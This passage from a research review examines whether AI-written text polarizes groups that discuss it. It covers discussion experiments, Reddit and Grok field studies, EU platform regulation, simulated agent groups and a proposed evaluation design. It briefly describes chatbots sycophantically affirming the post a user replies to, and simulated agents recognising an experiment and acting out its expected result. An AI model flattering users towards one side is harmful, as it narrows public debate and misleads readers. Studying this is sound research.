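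With the summarizing AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group where three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. With the AI that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. Students also thought this version did more to bring in new arguments, but they saw less difference between the two versions in relieving social pressure. This fits the idea that arguments were the main cause of the shifts.

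Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and four groups are far too few to establish a difference. The study also had no discussion without AI, so it is unclear whether the summarizing AI pushed two groups towards an extreme or failed to stop a shift that would have happened anyway. Still, the result hints that the effect of seeking common ground depends on the mix of views in the group. A compromise in a mixed group lies between the two camps, but in a one-sided group the easiest thing to agree on may be the view most members already hold.

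### What isolated readers would have said

All of these experiments examine AI in a social setting, but they don't all measure polarization, and few record what people reading the same AI text alone would have thought of it. The table compares the five experiments with the fullest accounts of their methods:

| Study | Main group outcome | Comparison without AI | Isolated readers' ratings of the AI's text |
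|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues | Who joined whom | Yes | None reported |
| Parisi and colleagues | Agreement and final splits | Yes | None reported |
| Vuk and colleagues | Arguments mentioned | Yes | None reported |
| Xia and colleagues | Shift in average opinion | No | None reported |
| Tessler and colleagues | Agreement on the issue | Yes | 155 outside raters |

The Habermas Machine is the exception. Its 155 raters, who took no part in the discussions, scored the group statements on nine qualities, including how polarizing they were. They rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but their scores for polarization showed no significant difference. Groups also seemed to converge in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the raters' scores roughly agree with the group results.

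That agreement only weakly supports single-reader evaluation. The raters compared AI statements with human ones, while the main experiment compared mediation with only reading other people's opinions. An average across all statements also can't show whether the statements that raters found most polarizing later divided their groups.

Researchers could test this more directly with the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments, which are public according to the 2026 article by Tessler and colleagues. New raters could read the statements alone and score how polarizing each one seemed. The researchers could then check whether those scores predicted the change in each group's opinions.

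The same exercise would be especially informative for the suggestions in Huq and colleagues' experiment. If raters rejected the individual suggestions, an ordinary safety evaluation would have caught the problem. If they accepted them, the experiment would come close to showing that messages that pass a test on isolated readers can still drive groups apart.

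## Observation of AI text on real platforms

Most of the group experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and the researchers decided who took part, what they discussed and which AI they used. On a public platform, people make those choices themselves and may argue for months. Researchers who study platforms can see what people write there, but they have to infer which text an AI helped write and what people would have written without it.

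### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (January 2026, revised August 2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 with the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, which should remove seasonal changes.

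The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by checking which party's members of Congress used the same phrases more often in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They also used software to score hostility and toxicity.

After the launch, liberal and conservative authors seemed to be moving apart politically and becoming more polite. Compared with the year before, comments by liberal authors moved 0.0030 towards the liberal end, and comments by conservative authors moved 0.0026 towards the conservative end. Hostility fell by about 0.004 and toxicity by about 0.002, although the toxicity result was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

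The shifts in slant amount to 7–9% of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call them substantial because they would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score 0, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others. The slant score is also a weak measure of ideology, since its correlation with each of seven other automated measures was at most about 0.03.

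### A problem with the comparison year

The way Wang and colleagues sorted authors raises a more serious doubt. They classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the whole autumn of the comparison year. Someone who happened to mention gas prices several times that autumn would count as conservative, and would probably look less conservative that winter because people had moved on to other topics. Most of this change would have happened by autumn 2022.

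The published estimates show this pattern. The table gives each camp's average slant relative to autumn 2021:

| | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal authors | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative authors | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

Liberal and conservative authors barely moved when ChatGPT arrived. Liberals moved left by 0.0001 and conservatives by 0.0003, which narrowed the gap between them very slightly. The reported polarization comes from subtracting the change over the first winter, when both groups had drifted towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier year's pattern, not an absolute divergence.

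They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched a year earlier and found shifts of almost the same size in the opposite direction. They took this as evidence that r/politics had not already been polarizing, but the sorting problem would produce the same result.

It could also explain why the effect was about four times as large among people who commented less often. Wang and colleagues think these people relied more on ChatGPT, partly because their comments became about three words longer relative to the year before. But an average based on few comments is less reliable, so it tends to drift back further. And the three-word difference arose because these people's comments became shorter in the first winter and stayed about the same length in the second, after the launch.

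The study therefore gives little evidence that ChatGPT pushed the two camps apart. Wang and colleagues could test this by sorting authors using only their comments from June to August 2021, which would remove the overlap.

The finding on civility is stronger because Wang and colleagues did not sort authors by hostility. Hostility barely changed in the first winter and fell in the second. However, ChatGPT launched three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, and people may have calmed down after the campaign. The fall in hostility was also about three times as large among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of AI. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and other people adapted. That would be an important effect on people who did not use AI, but anything else that calmed the whole forum could produce the same pattern.

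Hostile language can decrease without a decrease in affective polarization. The hostility score measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and someone can dislike the other party intensely but write about it politely.

### How polite replies could harden a thread

Wang and colleagues also propose a form of sycophancy as the mechanism, in which a person who asks a chatbot for help with a reply gets one that affirms the original post. Compared with replies that looked human, they found that replies that looked AI-assisted moved further from the writer's usual slant towards that of the post they answered. This evidence does not depend on the comparison year.

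Suppose someone posts that a city should scrap its new bus lanes, and ten people who broadly agree write replies. Without AI, six simply agree and four add a reservation, such as that the lanes help ambulances. If those four ask a chatbot for help and it argues the same side as the post, they may drop the reservation and give another reason to scrap the lanes. A moderator reading any one of the ten replies would find it polite, relevant and free of false claims, and would have no reason to remove it. The harm, if there is one, is that nobody in the thread mentions ambulances. The moderator would notice this only by comparing the whole thread with the one people would have written without AI.

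The same tendency would soften replies to opponents. If assistance moves a reply two points towards the side of the post it answers, and 80% of replies go to people on the author's own side, replies move away from the centre by an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. If only half do, the movements cancel out. The same chatbot could therefore make a like-minded forum more extreme and leave a mixed one unchanged.

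The evidence for this mechanism depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, which Wang and colleagues could not do reliably. They used four clues: a comment's length, its number of passive verbs, how predictable its wording was to GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), and its score from OpenAI's 2019 detector. They then counted the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores on the detector as AI-assisted.

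The median comment scored only 0.165 out of 1 for being human, even though three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT existed. One comment whose author credited ChatGPT scored 0.13. Since a quarter of all comments scored below 0.01, the cut-off was probably well under 0.13, so the study would have classed that comment as human.

Wang and colleagues argue that such errors average out over millions of comments. This is true of random errors, but the comments the detector flagged were also longer, which gave them more room to repeat phrases from the post. Repeated phrases move the slant score even if the commenter is arguing against them. The researchers could check this by applying the detector to comments from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If those flagged comments echoed the posts they answered too, ChatGPT can't be the reason.

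Even a perfect detector would not show cause and effect, because people choose when to use AI. Those who ask a chatbot to help with a political reply may already be more eager to agree, or less sure of their own view. ChatGPT also became available to almost everyone on the forum on the same day, so the study had no group of users without access and had to use an earlier year as its comparison.

### Asking Grok in public

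AI text is much easier to identify on X, because Grok replies under its own name when a user tags it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 80% of requests came in the middle of an existing thread, and 38% of exchanges involved politics. Users mostly wanted information (37%) or asked whether something was true (18%). Another 13% of requests challenged a view or sought arguments for one.

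*@GrokSet* (2026), an analysis of a separate collection of conversations, found that people often call on Grok as an authority to settle polarizing debates and rarely ask neutral questions. The apparent contradiction may come from how researchers classify requests. A user who posts "Is this true?" under an opponent's claim is both requesting verification and arguing. *@GrokSet* does not establish whether Grok's answers calm such arguments or inflame them.

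Most of these answers probably have little influence on public debate. The median answer received 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so there was typically no visible discussion for it to polarize. Three-quarters of users asked Grok only once. But the median doesn't reflect the few answers that many people see, and users who asked more than once were more likely to be debating (19% of their requests, compared with 10% for one-time users). Bobek and colleagues also had to leave out exchanges in which someone had deleted a post, and these may have included some of the angriest ones.

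In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined 1.67 million requests for fact-checks that English-speaking users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and 14% of the time one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Republicans and Democrats arguing in the same thread could therefore cite contradictory AI verdicts.

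The same researchers ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Many safety evaluations hide which model wrote a text to keep raters impartial, so they would miss this difference. A test on individual readers could detect it by naming the model and reporting results by party.

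X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers attach to posts. X shows a note only if contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it's helpful. This is stricter than a majority vote because one camp can't approve a note by itself. However, the contributors still judge the note without discussing it. X has begun to let AI systems write notes too, and Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact checking on social media* describes a three-month field test of one such system.

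Grok's answers go through no such vote and usually arrive within three minutes, whereas the first helpful note takes a median of 21 hours from the original post. For 86% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. By the time a note with support from both sides appears, people may already have argued over an unchecked answer.

### Acceptable outputs and aggregate harm

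*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general case against judging outputs one at a time. It defines sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's capacity to work out what it wants and act on it through accountable institutions. Its clearest example is a government agency that has to read public comments on a proposed rule. If people use AI to send the agency a million coherent, polite comments, it can't process them all. Fixing the model wouldn't help, because each comment is acceptable on its own.

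Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe two opposing dangers for public opinion. People who rely on the same few models may come to think alike, or chatbots that adapt to each user may harden the views people already hold. Both can happen together, since a model can be moderate on average and still agree with whoever is using it. They say it is hard to predict which will dominate, and that this depends on how personalized assistants become and what is profitable.

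Agreement can be harmful too, but an evaluator who measured only how much opinions differ would mistake it for success. Suppose 11 people vote on a factual question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they all ask one chatbot that is right 60% of the time and repeat its answer, they agree completely, but the majority is right 60% of the time.

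This is a position paper, and its argument about opinion relies mostly on laboratory studies. No published field study appears to have followed regular chatbot users for months to see whether their own opinions move towards the centre. The closest result from Reddit is a negligible shift of 0.0003 towards the liberal end in neutral authors' comments after ChatGPT's launch. Conlon and Schwardmann's study and DeliberationBench, both experiments on solo chats, had conflicting results. The argument shows that aggregate harm is possible even when no output is bad, but not how often it happens.

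### Who has to look for such effects

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit as a very large online platform (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have until January 2027 to comply, so their first assessments may not exist yet.

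ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Grok, by contrast, is part of X, which the Commission had already designated. The Commission has said that large AI models could fall under the act if they are integrated into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

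It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The designation rests on its web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. This matters for the bus-lane thread, where people asked a chatbot to draft a reply and pasted the result into a forum, probably without searching the web. If the chat function falls outside the duty, OpenAI may not have to consider these people. Reddit would still have to assess risks from its own service, but it can't see who had help from a chatbot.

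The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing against developers of such models on August 2, 2026. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the most advanced models commit to identifying systemic risks, writing a scenario for each one, testing the model, and monitoring it after release.

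An appendix to the code lists "risks to society as a whole" among the types of risk to consider. But it mentions democratic processes only under harmful manipulation, and EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes the wording as too abstract to act on. A chatbot that politely agrees with a post isn't obviously manipulating anyone, so a developer could test thoroughly for manipulation and never examine how threads change. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies' joint taskforce has discussed which manipulation scenarios are realistic, including ones with widely distributed AI-generated content. Such a scenario could include what people do with the content after reading it.

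Under Article 40 of the DSA, outside researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of limited use for a service where most conversations are private.

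No single company has all the data a study of polarization would need. X has records of who saw each of Grok's answers and what they posted next. Reddit has whole threads and its moderators' decisions, while OpenAI has the conversations in which people drafted their replies. Matching OpenAI's records to Reddit's comments would identify AI-assisted replies far better than any detector, but would also link private chats to public accounts, so researchers would first need strong privacy protections.

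## Simulated groups as a substitute for people

Simulating the participants with language models makes discussion experiments cheaper. The evaluator writes a profile for each of several agents, gives them a text, lets them exchange messages about it, and then asks each one for its opinion. Zhu and colleagues estimate that running three experiments with 771 simulated groups costs about $980. The original human experiments needed 3,213 people for the groups alone.

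The saving from using simulated participants is worthwhile only if they respond to discussion as people do. Researchers can check this by repeating past human experiments with simulated participants and comparing the results.

### A classic experiment without the polarization

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Xuan Liu and colleagues rebuilt Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, in which French students became more extreme after discussion. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group was like-minded, with none on the opposing side. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, and each then gave its own rating. The researchers ran 24 versions with three models, varying the wording of the agents' profiles and of the setting.

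The groups did not polarize. Their average moved slightly towards the midpoint, by 0.09 points. The versions differed a good deal (the standard deviation was 0.56), but these results are hard to reconcile with a true average rise of more than about 0.15 points. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, so the agents seem to have compromised.

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce polarization by adding a one-sentence rule to every agent's profile. Each rule represented a possible cause of polarization or, in the case of the last one, a possible brake on it:

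| Rule, in paraphrase | Effect on the group's shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | – | 2.5 |
| You would rather speak your mind than compromise | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| New arguments persuade you more easily | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| You care about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| The question is one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| You don't want to hold the group up | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last effect, which made groups less extreme, was statistically reliable. The rule about new arguments may have had a real effect that 24 runs were too few to confirm. The rule about speaking one's mind produced two and a half times as much discussion but barely changed opinions. An evaluator who judged a simulation by how lively its transcripts looked could easily mistake this for a realistic debate.

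The discussions without an added rule were very short, at 2.5 speaking turns among four agents. If a turn is one message, at least one agent usually said nothing. Agents that run on the same model may also know much the same arguments, so they would have few new ones to share. Under persuasive-arguments theory, that could explain why the group doesn't polarize.

### Groups that respond in the right direction

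Zhu and colleagues had more success with the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues on biases that can make leaders more warlike. They created an agent for each human participant and gave it a profile based on real survey answers. They also kept each group's size, its members' roles and the version of the text it had read. In each round, the agents saw the shared chat and either wrote a message or passed. At the end, each agent answered privately.

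Three tasks and two kinds of group (equals, or a leader with advisers) gave six comparisons with the human results. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of them. In four, the simulated and human effects also were either both significant or both not significant. Coin tosses would match at least five of the six directions about 11% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence. In two of the four comparisons that also matched on significance, the simulated and human effects still differed significantly in size.

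A test for polarization also has to get the spread of opinions right. Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of members' final answers within each group, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Equals: people | Equals: simulated | With a leader: people | With a leader: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and losses | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Hostile intent | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
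| Proposals from an adversary | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

Simulated members agreed too closely on two tasks and too little on the third, so an evaluator couldn't correct the results by widening the spread of answers equally on every task. The figures also cover only 879 of 1,619 possible pairs of human and simulated groups, because in the other pairs at least one agent gave no answer that the researchers could code.

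The transcripts suggest some reasons for the differences. Agents rarely changed their minds once they had stated a position, perhaps because they were instructed to stay in character. In the task on hostile intent, people tended to treat deaths as a sign that the other side had acted on purpose, while the agents focused on the phrase "without further information" and urged caution. If an AI summary upset people because of one detail, agents that gave that detail little weight would make the summary look safer than it is.

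Polarization often involves a text that affects some people differently from others. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of a task and a personal trait for such differences among participants who decided alone. People and agents matched on 91 of them, but only because the trait made no significant difference for either group. In the other 17, the trait made a significant difference for only one group, people in six cases and agents in 11. About five of the 108 would be significant by chance, so there may have been few real differences to find. Zhu and colleagues leave polarized issues to future research.

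The researchers also ran their simulated groups only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested 14 models on the same texts, but without profiles or discussion, so it is unknown whether a newer model would imitate groups better.

### Agents that do polarize

Other simulations have produced a lot of polarization. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) placed 1,000 agents in a social network, mostly using GPT-3.5. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its current opinion. It then either kept talking to an existing contact or accepted a random new one, and wrote a message to persuade it. Agents updated their opinions after reading the messages they received.

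At the start, 40% of agents were neutral. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The rest had split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp, and 49% to 88% of conversations took place within a camp.

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) also reports that agents moved towards extreme positions when they talked mainly to agents like themselves. In contrast, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which deliberately uniform agents debated for several rounds and came to agree.

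### Why the results conflict

Results depend partly on whether agents can choose their contacts. When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' own network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. The same agents could therefore produce two hostile camps or near-consensus, depending on who talked to whom. An evaluator who assigned agents to groups would miss any polarization that depends on agents choosing their own contacts.

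Like Liu and colleagues' agents, the French students had to talk to the group they were given and were told to reach agreement, so neither condition explains why the agents behaved differently.

Instructions help explain why the simulations differ. Piao and colleagues say they built in no rules about how opinions should change, but their procedure made every agent justify its view in each round and then try to persuade someone. Brauer and colleagues found that people become more extreme when they repeatedly state their views, so this procedure may encourage polarization. When Piao and colleagues told agents in an already polarized network to be open-minded, polarization fell by 11.8%.

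Small changes in how agents are described can change a simulation's results. In Liu and colleagues' simulated groups, one version of the agents' profiles produced an average shift of −0.44, compared with −0.09 overall. In a separate simulation about sharing money, the researchers wrote 26 versions of a sentence saying that the agent dislikes ending up with less than others. Half of the versions made agents contribute more often, and half made them contribute less often.

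*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies, suggests that prompts often decide the outcome. Six recent models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards a particular result. That figure is probably too high, because the models also flagged personality descriptions that human experts considered legitimate. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to display confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

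Agents may also work out what an experiment is about and act out the result they have read about. The six models correctly guessed a study's purpose from its instructions 65% of the time, compared with 51% for older models in a pilot of only 39 papers. In a rerun of a study on friends and enemies, some agents named the theory under test in their reasoning. When the auditors hid the relationships and made agents infer them from conversation, the pattern the theory predicts fell from 61% to 34% of cases.

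This complicates the obvious fix of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, which may follow an argument better but also be more likely to recognize the experiment. Recognition can't explain why the agents in Liu and colleagues' study didn't polarize, however, because agents acting out the classic result would have become more extreme.

The choice of model also matters because a model's own political lean can affect the results. Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed with each other and found that right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after one exchange, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Some agents also contradicted their assigned views, including a supposedly neutral one that declared strong support for the Democrats. When the researchers had agents check their own answers for consistency, the two camps ended up about the same size and the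 network still polarized. Without such a check, an evaluator could mistake the model's lean for the effect of a text.

### Groups that differ from their members

A model's behaviour in a group can be hard to predict from how it behaves on its own. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which agents repeatedly met in random pairs and each picked one of two words. Both gained points if their words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers compared the word an agent preferred before its first encounter with the word its group settled on.

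Groups sometimes magnified an initial preference, sometimes developed one that their members had lacked, and sometimes reversed it:

- **Created.** GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time.
- **Reversed.** Llama agents at first preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference flipped in groups of six or more.
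- **Different between models.** Agents based on four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his". Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

A simple majority vote can also magnify a preference but can't reverse one. The reversals probably arise because an agent's next choice depends on its memory of earlier encounters, and each model responds to those memories differently.

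These results show that tests of isolated agents can mislead about groups of agents, but are weak evidence about people. Agreeing on a word is not the same as forming an opinion, and Flint and colleagues did not intend the game to simulate human behaviour. When an evaluator does want to simulate people, the choice of model and the number of agents could each change the result. Liu and colleagues used groups of four and Piao and colleagues used a network of 1,000, which may be another reason their findings differ.

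### People in a simulated network

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by simulating only the surroundings and measuring the opinions of real people. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, had 122 people use an imitation of X for ten minutes. Each person was alone on the site with 30 GPT-4o-mini agents that had already posted about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some participants saw aggressive posts that took extreme positions, and others saw moderate posts that acknowledged doubts. The researchers also varied whether most posts supported or opposed the policy.

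On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the aggressive discussion as more polarized than the moderate one (4.46 compared with 3.35) and more emotional (3.58 compared with 2.44). They were also more likely to see it as a contest between groups. They wrote fewer comments in the aggressive discussion, averaging 0.28 each compared with 0.77, but their average opinion of basic income did not change significantly more than in the moderate one.

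That average could hide a change in how far apart people were. Individual changes of opinion varied more after the aggressive discussion, with a standard deviation of about 0.51 compared with 0.36 after the moderate one. A rough calculation suggests this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although a few people with large changes could have produced it. The difference doesn't show that people moved apart, since changes would also vary if supporters and opponents had both moved towards the middle.

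The study was still a single-reader evaluation, although its set-up resembled a social network. Participants never interacted with each other, and the agents posted nothing new during the ten minutes, so nobody answered the participants' comments. The study measured how people react to a quarrel that has already happened. Researchers would have to put several people on the same site and let everyone reply to find out whether they would quarrel themselves.

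### Choosing texts to test on people

Simulated groups are most useful for deciding what to test on people. Zhu and colleagues recommend them for this, and Liu and colleagues propose using simulations to narrow down explanations before checking them against human data. An evaluator could run hundreds of AI summaries through simulated groups, moderated and unmoderated, like-minded and mixed, then recruit people to test the combinations that gave the most worrying results.

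Suppose a developer has 120 summaries, 12 of which would polarize real groups. Suppose too that a simulation correctly classifies five out of six harmful summaries and five out of six harmless ones. These figures are invented, and no study has measured how accurately simulation identifies polarizing texts.

| | Simulation flags it | Simulation passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would polarize people | 10 | 2 | 12 |
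| Would not polarize people | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Total | 28 | 92 | 120 |

The developer would find 10 of the 12 harmful summaries by testing only the 28 flagged ones on people, for less than a quarter of the cost of testing them all. But it would miss two harmful summaries if it released the other 92 without testing them on people.

The real number could be much higher. Liu and colleagues' agents stayed near their starting average in a situation where people had polarized. In such a simulation, a harmful text and a harmless one might both leave opinions unchanged, so a pass would barely help distinguish them. Before running the test, the evaluator should at least check that the simulated groups polarize where human groups are known to.

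Adding simulated answers to a small human sample doesn't solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues tried this with participants who decided alone. When they used a quarter of the human data, their estimates of the texts' effects had an average error of 0.086 without simulated answers and 0.085 with them. When the human sample contained too many people of one kind, adding simulated answers increased the average error.

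Running more simulations would not make a passing result reliable either. Extra runs reduce random error, but agents that miss the detail people find upsetting could miss it every time.

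## What an evaluation of discussed AI output needs to measure

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to summarize Medicaid's new work requirement. From January 1, 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to work or do community service for at least 80 hours a month, or study half-time, to keep their coverage. Raters have approved the summary, and the views of people who read it alone did not become more extreme. The company now wants to know whether the summary will divide people who discuss it.

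The rule suits such a test because it has many supporters and many opponents. Li and colleagues used it in their experiment on preparing for a discussion, and it was the only one of their three topics for which they could always put both sides in a group.

### The text to compare it with

The single-reader half of the test could look like the experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so readers of opposing summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Summaries that stressed harms affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the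 middle, so a test should show the text where users will see it.

The control pages in that experiment had no summary, which is the right comparison for measuring what a summary adds. That control would work less well for studying discussion, because groups without a summary would have less to talk about. A better control for the Medicaid test is a human-written summary with the same arguments, length and position on the page. One supporter and one opponent of the rule should check both the AI and human summaries for fairness. The two summaries should also carry the same label, since people in the Grok experiment responded differently when they knew which AI had written a fact-check.

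The test needs more than one summary of each kind. If the only AI summary contained an inflammatory phrase, the test would measure the effect of that phrase rather than of the chatbot. The company could collect 20 AI summaries and 20 human ones, then give each group one at random. It should keep the raters' scores for all 40 to see whether the texts raters liked least were the ones that divided groups.

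If groups with the AI summary polarize more than the control groups, the difference comes from the text, because the control groups contain similar people discussing the same rule under the same conditions. The company can change the text, so it seems fair to hold a developer responsible for that difference once a test has revealed it. The company could reasonably object to being blamed for all the polarization in its discussion groups, since readers choose what to repeat, and few people blame a newspaper when a family argues about an article. The case for holding the developer responsible is also weaker if a user asked for one-sided arguments and then chose to spread them.

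### Forming the groups

A few days before the test, the company surveys potential participants about the rule. It then randomly assigns each person to a like-minded group, a mixed group or no group, using the survey answers to sort people by their views. It surveys them again on the day of the test and measures change from those new answers, so most of the usual softening of strong first answers will happen before the test begins.

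Groups of three would match Li and colleagues' experiment, making it easier to estimate how many groups the company needs. But one person in every mixed group would be outnumbered. Groups of four would allow an even split.

The company next randomly assigns one type of text to each whole group, so that people who talk to each other have read the same kind of summary. If participants can move between groups, it has to assign the text to larger units. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) used the same set-up as Huq and colleagues, in which people could change groups after each round. It therefore assigned whole sessions of 6 to 15 people to one kind of AI assistance, so that nobody could carry the effect of one kind into a group that had another.

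Dropout is a bigger problem in a group experiment than in a survey. If each person has a 6% chance of leaving, a group of three has a 17% chance of losing at least one member, and a group of six has a 31% chance. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people to get 1,173 who finished in complete groups. They found no significant difference in dropout between their conditions. The company should also check for such a difference, because a summary would look safer than it was if its angriest readers left the experiment.

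Software can reduce these losses. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform that can sort people into groups by their survey answers, hold them in a waiting room, and show the experimenter who has stopped responding. The experimenter can then replace that person during the session. In the platform's first 12 months of public access, 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants. Both Li and colleagues and Parisi and colleagues ran their experiments on it.

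Putting people in like-minded groups raises an ethical problem, because the company expects some of them to become more extreme. Participants should know beforehand that they will discuss politics with strangers and can leave at any time and still be paid. An ethics committee should review the plan, as one did for Li and colleagues. Afterwards, the company should explain how it formed the groups and give everyone the other side's best arguments. With these safeguards, the risk seems acceptable, because friends who agree with each other already talk about politics every day, and the alternative is to show the summary to far more people who have not agreed to be tested on.

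### When to ask for opinions

Participants rate the rule before reading, after reading, and after discussion, much as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Each survey should ask several questions about the rule, because a single answer is noisy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on people who individually read AI output or talked to an AI, used three questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and repeated them immediately after the reading or conversation. Li and colleagues used one question with seven possible answers.

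The surveys can affect the discussion. Someone who has written down "strongly oppose" may feel committed to that position, and detailed questions may prompt people to think about the issue in new ways. Li and colleagues kept their first survey to a single question for that reason. The company could also have a random half of the groups skip the middle survey. If those groups end up with the same opinions as the others, the middle survey probably didn't affect the discussion.

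People who read alone also answer three times, and watch an unrelated video while the others talk. Another group answers all the surveys without reading or discussing anything, which shows how much opinions change just from being surveyed repeatedly (panel conditioning). This change should cancel out when the company compares the two texts, but the company needs to measure it before saying that either text brought people together or drove them apart.

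A final survey a month later would show whether the effects last. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which tested conversations with partisan chatbots, measured its main outcomes again after at least a month. In the Medicaid test, the explanation and opposing arguments that participants receive at the end could weaken any lasting effect, so every condition should get the same material. The company should take little reassurance from a small difference a month later, because this material may have reduced it.

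### One summary for everyone or one for each person

So far, everyone in a group has read the same summary. In practice, people often ask a chatbot separately and get different answers. The company therefore needs a third set of groups, in which each member reads a summary the chatbot wrote for that person.

Personal summaries differ from a shared one in two ways. They vary by chance, and they may adapt to the user's politics. To separate these, the company could add a fourth set of groups whose members receive different summaries chosen at random:

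| What members of a group read | What the comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|
| One shared AI summary | – |
| Different AI summaries, chosen at random | The effect of variety |
| AI summaries written for each member | The effect of adapting to the user |

It is hard to predict which version would polarize a like-minded group most. Randomly varied summaries give members more new arguments to exchange. Adapted summaries may be more one-sided, but members with similar politics may all receive the same arguments and have little new to tell each other. In a mixed group, adapted summaries could lead people to argue about whose chatbot is right.

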